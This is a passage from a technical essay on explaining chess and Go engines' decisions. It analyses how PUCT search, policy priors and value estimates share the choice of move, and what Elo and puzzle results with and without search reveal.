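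Researchers can also try to split a score after the engine has produced it. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces from the board, reruns Stockfish, and credits each piece with its average effect on White's winning chances. In a level position with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook adds 0.28 and the queen subtracts 0.56. Stockfish never calculated this sum, although it resembles a hand-written one. Stockfish searched each altered position for a tenth of a second, so the figures mix the effects of evaluation and search.

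### Measuring the tree's share

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, which may differ from one input to another. Completeness should be measured the same way, because a tree may explain nearly all of a decision in a position with a forced checkmate and very little of one in a quiet position. Researchers can test this by changing one factor in the decision and seeing whether the move changes.

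Researchers can remove the search and play the move with the highest prior, which shows what the policy head would have chosen alone. They can replace the priors, for example with equal ones, to see how much the choice depended on how the priors directed the search. They can also replace the leaf values with a constant or another evaluation, or force the search to explore a move it had skipped and see whether that move overtakes the others.

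The invented position with three moves and eleven visits shows how the results can differ. Moves A, B and C had priors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and leaf values of +0.10, +0.30 and +0.60.

| Change | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 0 | B |
| Remove the search | – | – | – | A |
| Make the priors equal | 2 | 3 | 6 | C |
| Set every leaf value to zero | 7 | 4 | 0 | A |
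| Force one visit to C, then allow nine more | 7 | 6 | 8 | C |

The last search has 21 visits. Without the forced visit, C would still have none at that point. Each change produces a different move, so the choice of B depended on the search, the priors that guided it and the values it found.

A constant replacement value removes all information about the positions, whereas a hand-written evaluation keeps some of it, so the two tests may give different results. A move that stays the same is harder to interpret. If the policy head and the search both favour it, removing the search doesn't change the move, even though the visit counts selected it in the original run. A single position can't separate the two influences in that case, so researchers need many positions, including ones where the policy head and the search disagree.

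## How the network's first preference and the searched values share the decision

The priors and the searched values both affect the visit counts, and the balance between them depends on how long the search runs. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the PUCT rule steers the visits towards the solution of an optimisation problem that rewards high value and penalises departures from the priors. The penalty shrinks as visits accumulate, so the searched values gain influence. The rule's designers had arrived at it by hand, independently of this mathematics.

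### The problem the search approximately solves

Suppose a program could divide its visits among the legal moves in any proportions. Let y(a) be the share that goes to move a, with the shares adding up to 1. The best shares, written π(a), are the ones that maximise this expression:

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

Here q(a) is the average value the search has found for the move, and P(a) is its prior. The first sum is the expected value of a move picked at random in these proportions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets the price of moving away from the priors:

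λ = c · √N / (K + N)

The constant c comes from the PUCT rule, N is the number of visits the moves have received so far, and K is the number of legal moves (|A| in the paper). λ rises until N equals K, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, although the paper describes it as decreasing with N.

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of share from one move to another can't improve the total, so a little extra share must be worth the same for every move. The derivative of the expression with respect to y(a) is q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a). Setting it equal to a common value α and solving for the share gives:

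π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

α is the number that makes the shares sum to 1. It must be higher than the highest q(a), or some share would be negative or infinite. Above that point, the sum of the shares falls steadily as α rises, so a computer can find α by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

The link to PUCT comes from rewriting the exploration bonus. A move with n(a) visits has a current share of (1 + n(a)) / (K + N), where the extra visit per move avoids division by zero. The PUCT score then becomes q(a) plus λ · P(a) divided by the current share, which is the derivative above. PUCT therefore gives the next visit to the move whose extra share would improve the total most. Grill and colleagues prove that this move's current share never exceeds its best share, so each visit tends to bring the counts closer to π.

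If π stayed fixed, no move's current share could differ from its best share by more than (K − 1) / (K + N), which is 3.5 percentage points with 30 legal moves and 800 visits. This bound doesn't hold in a real search, because π changes as new leaf values change the averages and as λ changes with every visit.

### The three-move example again

In the invented position from earlier, moves A, B and C have priors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and values of +0.10, +0.30 and +0.60, and c is 1.5. The table compares the formula's shares, which assume all three values are known from the start, with the visits a PUCT search actually makes.

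| Visits | λ | Formula: A | B | C | Actual visits: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.146 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 17 | 21 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 56 | 54 | 890 |

At 10 visits, the formula gives C about a quarter of the visits, but the actual search gives it none. The search hasn't measured C yet and is using the stand-in value of 0. With 0 instead of +0.60, the formula's shares are 0.48, 0.49 and 0.03, much closer to the search's actual shares. So the formula describes the search well here if it uses the values the search has, which may be very different from the values it would measure.

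The search first tries C on visit 37, when C's bonus has grown large enough. Because C's value is good, the next 47 visits also go to C, and it becomes the most visited move at visit 58. If C's value had been known from the start, the formula would have put C ahead at visit 17. The delay still affects the visit shares at 100 visits, since all 21 of B's visits came before the search first tried C. By 1,000 visits, the actual shares are within about a tenth of a percentage point of the formula's.

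In the last row, A's higher prior gives it slightly more visits than B, although its value is much lower. The most visited move is clearly the best one here, but the visit counts put the two rejected moves in the wrong order. The average values are a better guide to which came closer to being played.

A also keeps 56 visits long after the search has found two better moves, because the penalty grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call a penalty of this type "mass-covering" and use it to stop a chess network from concentrating on a single move during training. If the prior and the shares swapped places in the KL divergence, the best shares would be proportional to P(a) · exp(q(a) / λ), and A would get about 0.03 percent of 1,000 visits instead of 5.6 percent. The actual rule is more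 useful to a reader who would have played A, since it leaves dozens of positions in the tree that bear on why A was worse.

### Small budgets and large ones

With only two legal moves, the formula favours the move with the lower prior once its value exceeds the other's by 2λ times the difference between their priors. If the priors are 0.90 and 0.10, and c is again 1.5, the less favoured move needs an advantage of 0.63 after 10 visits, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1. After 1,000 visits it needs 0.08, and after a million only about 0.002. The choice therefore depends largely on the prior when the search is small and on the values when it is large. This shift is slower in Leela because its c grows with the number of visits, as Sandmann and colleagues note.

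These thresholds again assume that the values are known. A real search with a small budget relies on the prior even more, for reasons Grill and colleagues give. When the search finds a strong leaf, the average value changes at once, but the counts need many more visits to reflect it. Counts are also coarse, since with five visits each move's share can only be a multiple of one fifth.

The argument was tested in a scaled-down version of MuZero, modified to replace the visit shares with π. The program used π to choose moves, to steer the search and as the training target for the policy head. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the unmodified version with 5 simulations per move and only slightly better with 50; the two began to perform comparably at about 24. This is the expected pattern if the visit counts roughly approximate π and get closer to it with more simulations.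 However, the game has at most 18 actions, and none of the experiments used a board game.

With 50 simulations, most of the remaining gain came from using π inside the search. Grill and colleagues suggest that this is because positions deeper in the tree still have few visits. The same is true of large budgets in chess or Go. The root may have a million visits and a tiny λ, but positions near the edge of the tree have only a handful each, so the priors there still determine which replies the search examines. Those replies affect the averages that reach the root, so a decision that the formula attributes to the values can still depend heavily on priors further down.

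Sandmann and colleagues studied more directly how the decision shifts from the network's first preference to the searched values in chess. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy head ranks a wrong move highest and ran the full engine on them at different search budgets.

| Search budget (nodes) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine plays the solution | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

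With one node, the engine plays the policy head's top-ranked move, so the first figure is necessarily zero. With eight nodes, search already overrides the policy head's choice in more than half of the puzzles. In a second set of 23,601 puzzles that the policy head already solved, the engine still played the right move at least 99.98 percent of the time at every node count, so search corrected many errors and introduced almost none.

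The first set is easier for search than one might expect of puzzles the policy head failed. The policy head gave the solution a median probability of 16 percent, so the search would usually try it early. A move with a probability of 0.1 percent would be a much harder test. The set also includes only puzzles where the policy head found the player's later moves once the first had been played. Such near misses may be common, however. For a stronger Leela network, Miłosz and colleagues found that the solution was the policy head's second choice in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed.

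### What overrules the prior

In these puzzles, the value head, another output of the same network, is the main reason the search overrides the prior. Before the first move, the value head estimates the player's chance of winning at 21.6 percent on average, and it rates a draw as the most likely result. After the solution move, the average rises to 75.6 percent. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the estimate is higher after the solution than after the move the policy head ranked highest. The search contributes by reaching the position after the solution move, which the value head then rates as good.

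The search also depends on the value head recognizing that the solution wins. Sandmann and colleagues ran a separate search with the settings used to generate Leela's training data, and the solution was not the most visited move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of the 49, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search gave the move few visits. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them.

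The saved tree shows that a higher average value overturned the prior, but that average may consist entirely of value-head outputs, so the reason for a decision made by search may still be unreadable.

The exception is a line that reaches the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score that anyone can check. In 45.6 percent of the puzzles above, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where the mate is only three plies from the root. A search could solve these by reaching the mate, or it could favor the right move before then because the value head rated an intermediate position favorably. The solve rates don't distinguish between the two.

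### Measuring how much of the tree is exact

A program could measure the share of exact leaves with a simple addition to the search. It would label each simulation by whether the network or the rules scored its last position, and keep two totals for each root move. With plain averages, the exact share of a move is then:

exact share = simulations that ended in a finished game / all simulations through the move

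A measure of how much of a searched value comes from exact scores rather than network estimates should count simulations, not distinct positions. The network evaluates an ordinary position only once, but a search can return to the same checkmate many times, and each return adds another exact score to the average.

Sandmann and colleagues describe both kinds of leaf but don't report their proportions. The share of leaves with exact values is probably close to zero in most openings and middlegames, since few lines get near the end of the game. It should be higher in simple endgames and near a forced mate.

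The count would need a separate category for positions that Leela's search scores as draws because they have occurred twice. The rules of chess require a third occurrence, so these scores come from a programmer's shortcut. Results looked up in an endgame database would need another category, because they are exact but a person can't verify them at a glance.

The exact share is also a poor measure of importance. Suppose a move has 1,000 visits and an average value of +0.25, and 50 of its simulations ended in checkmate for the agent. The exact share is 5 percent, but those mates contribute +0.05, a fifth of the average. All 50 may depend on blunders that no competent opponent would make. But a handful of exact leaves can settle a decision if they cover every reply to a forced mate.

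A better test would adapt two changes tried earlier on the three-move example. Researchers could set the network's leaf values to zero, keep the exact values from finished games, and see whether the program still plays the same move. If it does, they could also make the priors equal, to check whether the priors alone explain the choice. If the program still plays the move after both changes, finished games in the tree strongly support it. In a quiet middlegame position, the search may not reach any finished games. The first change would then leave all the moves tied on value, and the priors would determine the choice.

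## How strongly the network plays with and without search

Playing whole games without search shows how much of the program's strength depends on it, while removing search from one decision shows whether it changed that move. Researchers have built two kinds of player to test playing strength without search. A policy-only player runs the network once and plays the move with the highest prior. A value-only player runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that the network rates worst for the opponent. Papers on searchless chess usually count the value-only player as searchless because its tree is one ply deep and contains no replies.

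The results come as Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) reported a tournament between the finished AlphaGo Zero and earlier Go programs. The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which chose moves using only its policy.

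| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, policy only | 3,055 |

The programs that searched had five seconds per move. While a smaller version of the network was training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would have been enough for up to 20,000 simulations. The policy-only player used one network evaluation per move.

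The gap of 2,130 points literally implies odds of about 200,000 to one. Nobody could confirm those odds by playing the two against each other, and the figure depends on the programs rated between them, so the gap is best read as meaning that the network with search wins practically always. The raw network was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion in 2015. That difference gives the raw network an expected score of 37 percent against AlphaGo Fan.

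*ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes a later Go program, reports that doubling the simulations per move added about 200 Elo even to the final model. At that rate, ten doublings, from one simulation to about a thousand, would add 2,000 Elo, close to the AlphaGo Zero gap. But the gain per doubling may not stay constant, and the two figures come from different programs. The paper attributes the gain to the network's limited capacity. A network that already ranked the best move first in every position would gain nothing from more search.

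### Two chess networks at three settings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in chess on AlphaZero and T82, an older convolutional Leela network. Each network played with its policy alone, with its value estimates alone, and with a search of 400 simulations. The tournament had 11 players, and each pair played 400 games, for a total of 22,000.

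| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search made AlphaZero 693 Elo points stronger than its policy head playing alone, and Leela 566 points stronger. With search, AlphaZero should therefore score about 98 percent against its own policy head, and Leela about 96 percent. Leela's policy head is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, but Leela still gained almost as much from search. The margins of error are between 16 and 25 points.

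Leela's value-only player, which looks only one ply ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Leela's newer, better network therefore replaced some of the search that AlphaZero did with its older network.

The policy-only player uses one network evaluation per move, the value-only player uses one for each legal move (perhaps 20 to 30 in a chess position), and the search uses up to 400. With 20 legal moves, each step to the right in the table therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by up to 20. Leela gained 126 points from the first step and 440 from the second. The second gain was probably larger because the search examines replies and uses the priors to choose which ones, whereas the value-only player evaluates every legal move, including absurd ones, without using the policy head.

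Four hundred simulations is also a small search. AlphaZero used twice as many per move in training and nearly five million per move in its match against Stockfish, so search probably adds more in match play than the table shows.

### Why ratings from different pools cannot be subtracted

Ruoss and colleagues' best-known result is for their own network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. It predicts a value for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without searching a tree. Playing blitz (fast games) on Lichess, a free chess site, it reached a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots.

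Leela with 400 simulations finished 559 Elo points ahead of the searchless transformer in the tournament where both played, which means an expected score of 96 percent for Leela. The transformer's 2895 rating is higher than Leela's 2858, but the two ratings don't both come from that tournament, so they don't show that the transformer is stronger.

Game results determine only the differences in Elo between players who have met, directly or through shared opponents. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the human and bot rating scales. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament ratings by assigning the transformer 2299, its rating against bots. If they had used its rating against humans, 2895, every rating in the table above would be 596 points higher and the gaps between players would be the same.

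Another player's ratings in the two pools probably wouldn't differ by the same 596 points. Besides poor calibration, Ruoss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, and both concern this agent's particular weaknesses. The transformer was bad at finishing won games, and bots play on when they are losing badly, whereas people tend to resign. It also made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

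The measured value of search varies with the setting in which the games are played. Against bots on Lichess, Leela's T82 network rated 2224 on policy alone and 2620 with 400 simulations, a gap of 396 points. In the tournament, the gap was 566 points with the same network and search budget, 170 more than on Lichess.

Even a shared anchor does not make ratings comparable across papers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) cites a rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy-only player, taken from an earlier edition of Ruoss and colleagues' paper. The later edition gives that player 1777, although the 270-million-parameter transformer is rated 2299 in both editions. A 100-point difference between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference in playing strength.

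### Newer Leela networks

The strongest of these searchless players use Leela's transformers. Monroe and colleagues tested Leela-CF, a network with 191 million parameters, on a scale that again puts Ruoss and colleagues' transformer at 2299. Leela-CF was rated 2374 when it played its top policy move and 2466 when it picked the best value after one ply, each with a margin of error of a little under 40 points. Monroe and Chalmers tested an earlier Leela transformer, which was rated 2347 and 2385.

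Looking one ply ahead thus added 92 points to the newer network and 38 to the earlier one, compared with 126 for T82 and 215 for AlphaZero. This could mean that a better policy head leaves less for the value head to correct. But Leela-CNN, an older convolutional network in the same tournament as Leela-CF, gained only 72 points even though it had the weakest policy head of the Leela networks, at 2096.

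No player in the tournament with Leela-CF ran a full search, so the tournament can't show how much search adds to that network. But Monroe and colleagues separately played the full Leela engine with Leela-CF against the same engine with Leela-CNN, for 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The shortest limit allowed roughly 160,000 simulations per game and the longest 640,000. Leela-CF won by 112, 111 and 105 points, compared with a lead of 278 points on policy alone.

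Search apparently makes up for part of a weaker network's disadvantage. This is plausible because the weaker network makes more mistakes that a search can correct. However, the two comparisons used different openings and different sets of opponents. Nearly half of the games with search were also draws, which keeps ratings close together, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

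### "Grandmaster" play and puzzle scores

Ruoss and colleagues call their agent's play against people grandmaster-level, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses the same term for Leela's BT4. Miłosz and colleagues, who worked with the same network, write "master" instead. They point out that the only evidence from games against people is blitz on Lichess and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits, where a grandmaster has hours to think.

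The objection is fair, and it matters for any argument that a network doesn't need its search tree. Blitz gives a person very little time to search, so a network that beats people at blitz has shown that its quick judgment is better than theirs, which is less than showing that it can match a grandmaster who has time to calculate.

Puzzle scores, a second common measure, are an even less reliable guide to strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' results, AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6 percent of 10,000 puzzles and the searchless transformer solved 95.4 percent. AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in games, but judging by puzzles alone, its search would look almost useless.

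To separate puzzle accuracy from playing strength, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for another 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions, after removing every puzzle they would use for testing. Its accuracy rose from 93.85 to 96.80 percent overall, and from 60 to 68 percent on puzzles rated 2400 or above. These were by far the largest puzzle gains in their study. The same training lowered the network's playing strength by 258 Elo. Over 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

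They attribute the loss of strength to a mismatch between the training positions and the positions the network meets in its own games. A puzzle always contains a decisive move, but most positions in a game do not, so a network trained on puzzles may choose tactical moves where a quiet move is needed. The experiment did not test this last claim, because it measured the loss of strength without examining the moves that caused it.

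They trained another network through self-play with a very strong incentive to spread its probabilities over many moves. It still solved 83 percent of the 10,000 puzzles, but it lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

### Buying strength in training or at the board

An engine builder with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it on training a better network or on a longer search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the choice in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style agents on boards of different sizes. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), their ratings r rose with the logarithm of the training compute C, and the slope b was the same for every board size:

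r = a + b · log₁₀ C

An Elo rating r equals 400 · log₁₀ γ plus a constant, where γ is the player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their γ values. The straight line therefore means that γ grows in proportion to C raised to the power b/400, so every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by the same factor.

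Jones also found that training compute and search compute could replace each other according to a simple rule, with playing strength held constant. Jones was surprised, having expected search compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it might meet.

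*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) replots one set of Jones's results that separates the effect of search from that of training. The agent always trained with 64 nodes per move, and only the number of nodes at play time varied, so any difference in strength came from the search. Strength rose with the number of nodes regularly enough that a curve fitted to part of the data accurately predicted the rest.

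A larger network also needs more compute for each visit. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, gave Connect Four agents of different sizes the same amount of compute per move, so an agent whose network took ten times as much compute to run got a tenth of the simulations. Strength rose with network size up to a point, then stopped following that trend. The trend held for larger networks when the agents had more compute per move. With little compute, a large network can't run enough simulations to make full use of its size.

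Two agents of equal strength can therefore have very different trees. One may use a well-trained network and a few dozen visits, and the other a weaker network and many thousands. The second agent's tree would contain more of the work behind its moves, so a rating alone doesn't show how much of a decision the tree explains. The trade-off between training and search has so far been measured in simple games, and Jones warned that the smooth relationship between compute and strength in Hex might not hold in other games.

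### Searches behind the searchless player

The policy head is trained on the results of searches, so a network's strong play without search doesn't show that search was unnecessary. The policy-only AlphaGo Zero played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan after learning from millions of earlier searches.

The amount of search that went into training the Leela transformers is easy to estimate. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on games in which an older Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. Training took 3.7 million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 15 billion positions. If every position received a full search, the training targets summarise about nine trillion nodes. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF in much the same way. In early experiments, they found that networks learned to play about equally well from games by convolutional networks and from games by transformers.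 They concluded that how well the network and search that generated the games play together matters far more than that network's architecture.

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer plays without searching, but all its training labels came from a different search, Stockfish's. Stockfish evaluated 15.3 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, which would take one computer about 24 years. In the tournament, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was 412 points stronger than the transformer, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

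These comparisons are arguably unfair to searchless play, because a policy head trained on visit counts learns to guide a search rather than to choose the best move outright, and it learns from positions that arise when both sides search. Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both handicaps by letting BT4 play itself without search and training it on the results. Their best version gained about 17 Elo, a figure they caution is inflated because they picked the best of many runs. The experiment lasted only 2,000 steps, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training. Still, the gain was far smaller than the 566 Elo that a search of 400 simulations added to T82.

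### What average strength hides

If a network plays very well without a tree, the tree may be unnecessary for most moves. But a rating averages over whole games, and a few moves can decide a game.

By a rough calculation, search could account for the entire gap in strength between T82's policy-only player and the version with 400 simulations by improving only about 6 percent of moves. The policy-only player should score 3.7 percent against the version with search. If the two play equally well, except that the policy-only player has a chance e of making a game-losing mistake at each of its 40 moves, its expected score is 0.5 × (1 − e)^40, which equals 0.037 when e is about 6 percent. Real mistakes seldom lose a game on their own, so the true share of moves that matter could be considerably larger.

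Ruoss and colleagues found that a 9-million-parameter version of their transformer matched Stockfish's first choice in about 63 percent of test positions. Monroe and colleagues report a "policy accuracy" of 58.5 percent for a 4-million-parameter network, which presumably means how often its top move was the one that Leela's 600-node search visited most. If so, both networks disagreed with a search over the best move about four times in ten.

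These figures don't measure how often a search overrules its own network, because both networks were small and a stronger program did the searching in each case. A search that starts from its own priors should agree with them more often. Monroe and colleagues point out that no network could get close to 100 percent, because Leela's self-play is partly random and many positions have several good moves. A large part of the disagreement must therefore be harmless. How often search changes the move is different from how often the change matters, and Elo measures neither directly.

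Sometimes extra search doesn't help at all. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, with a lost position, set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Without any search, their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and judged a draw the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still evaluated the position as heavily lost for the defender. They chose the example to showcase the network, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

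Without search, a network can also have trouble finishing a won game. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned the same value, 100 percent, for every move that leads to a forced mate. In one game, a smaller version could have mated in three moves but chose a line that took five. Doing this once is harmless, but the network doesn't remember its earlier moves, so it may switch to another winning plan every turn until it makes a mistake and draws or loses. To prevent this in games against people and bots, Ruoss and colleagues had the program consult Stockfish whenever its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, and play the one Stockfish preferred. The "searchless" agent therefore sometimes relied on Stockfish's search to finish those games.

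The priors partly indicate where search is likely to matter. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 231,739 positions from their puzzles and found that BT4's first choice was wrong in 6,840, or 3 percent. In about a third of those, the network gave the right move a probability above 30 percent, so even a short search would probably try both that move and the network's first choice. In another 390, it gave the right move less than 5 percent. Search could help most in these positions, but it is also slowest to try the right move in them.

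## Moves the search never examines

The search may end before it visits a move with a low prior, which leaves that move with a visit count of zero in the saved tree. It may also visit a good move once or twice, get bad leaf values and not return, so the move has a count of one or two and a poor average. Or it may visit a move many times without trying the reply that decides whether the move works. The move then has a large count, but the reply below it has a count of zero.

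### The value of an untried move

First-play urgency, the value the program uses for a move it hasn't tried, affects how widely it searches. AlphaZero sets this value to 0. The search is therefore broad in a losing position, where every move tried so far has a negative average and any untried move looks better. It is narrow in a winning position because an untried move needs a large bonus to compete. If the leading move averages +0.80, the untried move's bonus has to exceed the leading move's by more than 0.80 before the program will try it.

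Leela avoids this by valuing an untried move at the current position's average value minus a reduction. Sandmann and colleagues list the default for match play as 0.33. Leela multiplies that by the square root of the combined prior of the moves it has already tried, so the reduction approaches 0.33 once it has tried the moves with the highest priors. In Wu's paper, KataGo uses the same formula with 0.2 instead of 0.33. Both engines therefore treat an untried move as somewhat worse than the position's average value so far, whoever is winning.

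The wait for a first visit follows from the PUCT rule. Let u be the stand-in value, S the highest score among the moves already tried, and g = S − u the gap between them. A move with prior P gets its first visit when

u + c · P · √N > S

and solving for N, the number of visits to the position, gives

N > (g / (c · P))²

Halving the prior quadruples the wait. Leela's c starts at 1.745, and g might be 0.35 in an ordinary position, which is the full reduction plus a little for the leading move's own bonus. Leela's c also grows during the search, roughly as 1.745 + 3.894 · ln(1 + N / 38,739), and this matters a great deal for the least likely moves:

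| Prior | Visits needed if c stays at 1.745 | Visits needed with Leela's growing c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4 |
| 1% | 400 | 385 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 million | 174,000 |

These priors are the ones the search uses, after Leela has flattened the policy head's output. Suppose the policy head gives four moves probabilities of 70, 25, 4.9 and 0.1 percent. Flattening raises the last to about 0.5 percent, and the search then first tries that move after about 1,400 visits instead of 14,000. Changing the temperature, the reduction or the growth of c could therefore add a move to the tree or remove it, even if the network stayed the same.

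The same calculation explains why C goes unvisited for so long in the invented three-move example, where its prior is 0.05 and c is 1.5. After 35 visits, C's score is 0.444 and B's is 0.448, so B gets visit 36. B's score then falls to 0.443 while C's rises to 0.450, and C gets visit 37. With a gap of 0.443, the formula gives 35 visits, which is slightly off because the gap keeps changing as the other moves are visited. If C's prior were 0.01 and the other 0.04 went to A, C would get its first visit after about 480 visits. That is 13 times as long, rather than the 25 times that a fixed gap would imply, because the leader's bonus has shrunk by then.

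### Why the search would get there eventually

A PUCT search that ran forever would try every legal move. If one move stayed untried, its bonus, c · P · √N, would grow without limit. At least one other move would receive a fixed fraction of all the visits or more, so its bonus would shrink towards zero, and its average value can't exceed +1. The search would therefore eventually choose the untried move. This holds for any move with a prior above zero, and every legal move has one because the function that turns the policy head's output into probabilities never produces an exact zero.

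The same argument applies at every position in the tree, so in the limit the search tries every reply and every answer to it. But the argument gives no useful bound on how long this takes. In 2007 Coquelin and Munos studied UCT, an older tree search with a similar guarantee, and showed that the time it needs to settle on the right move can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

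Sacrifices show the difficulty on a small scale. Take a move with a prior of 1 percent that looks 0.35 worse than the leader until the player finds the follow-up, which also has a prior of 1 percent. The position in which the follow-up becomes possible needs about 400 visits before the search tries it. Since the sacrifice looks bad, those visits arrive slowly, at a rate that falls as the search goes on. With c fixed at 1.745 the root would need about 65 million visits, and with Leela's growing c about 900,000. AlphaZero's match searches reached nearly five million visits, so the settings decide whether a search of that size would find the idea. (The sum leaves out the opponent's reply in between, which would lengthen the wait unless it were forced.)

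### Dropped after one bad value

Once a move has a visit, the network's estimate of the resulting position replaces the stand-in. The bonus also halves, because the rule divides it by one plus the visit count. A move that has n visits and an average that lies g below the leading score gets its next visit when

N > ((1 + n) · g / (c · P))²

A move with a prior of 5 percent would normally get its first visit after about 16 visits to the position. If that visit returns a value 0.80 below the leading score, the second comes only after about 340 visits to the position, and if the second is equally bad, the third comes after about 760. An 800-simulation search would then visit the move only three times, and those visits would depend on the value head's estimates for the position the move leads to and the positions immediately after it.

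A move that the search visits once and then drops is easier to notice than an unvisited move. The tree records its visit count and its poor average value, so a reader who doubts the value can see which position to check. But a count of one looks like a considered rejection, when the value is a single estimate from the network.

### How often Leela's search missed the solution

Sandmann and colleagues used puzzles to measure how much these omissions weaken the engine in practice. Leela's engine solved nearly all of the 8,648 puzzles that its policy head got wrong, but only with enough search. To see how much of the delay came from the priors, they ran the engine again with priors read from the network's second-to-last layer, before the final layer's bias toward safer moves had taken full effect. They left the value head unchanged.

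| Search budget (nodes) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal priors | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Priors from the second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The second set of priors gave the solution a median probability of 26 percent instead of 16. This raised the solve rate by more than 20 percentage points at eight nodes but by almost nothing at 2,048. The comparison favors the second set because it uses puzzles that the final layer gets wrong. On the 23,601 puzzles that the normal network already solved, the engine with the second set solved 76.7 percent at one node but 98.6 percent at eight.

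With normal priors, 71 puzzles remained unsolved at all six search budgets. Slightly more were unsolved at 2,048 nodes, so in a few cases the engine found the solution in a shorter search and lost it in a longer one. Sandmann and colleagues don't report how many visits the missed solutions received, so it is unclear whether the engine never tried them or tried them and gave up.

Their run with Leela's training settings, which missed the solution in 49 puzzles, settles that question for a different search. Those settings give each untried root move a temporary value of +1, the value of a certain win, so in practice the program evaluates every root move at least once. The search stops when further visits barely change each move's share of the visits, which took a median of 861 visits. On average, the solution received 93.1 percent of the visits.

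The search had therefore tried the solution even in those 49 puzzles, and it usually turned to other moves because the value head misevaluated the resulting position. A guaranteed first visit can't help in those cases. It may have helped in other puzzles, because the engine in its normal settings missed 2.2 percent of the puzzles at 800 nodes, while the training search missed only 0.6 percent. This comparison is weak evidence because the two searches also differed in noise, temperature and stopping rule.

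### A missing reply

A root move can have thousands of visits and still have a good average only because the search never tried a particular reply. The prior a reply needs to get a first visit depends on how many visits its parent position has, and that number falls quickly further down the tree. With the same c and g as before, when a position has 100 visits, the search has not yet tried replies with priors below about 2 percent. The cut-off is about 4.5 percent at 20 visits and above 6 percent at 10.

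Averaging can hide a strong reply even when the search tries it. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which 29 leave the agent at +0.30 and one wins for the opponent by force. If each reply gets the same number of visits, the agent's move averages +0.26, even though it loses against correct play. The search corrects this by shifting visits to the winning reply, but only after it has detected the win, which may require searching a few plies deeper.

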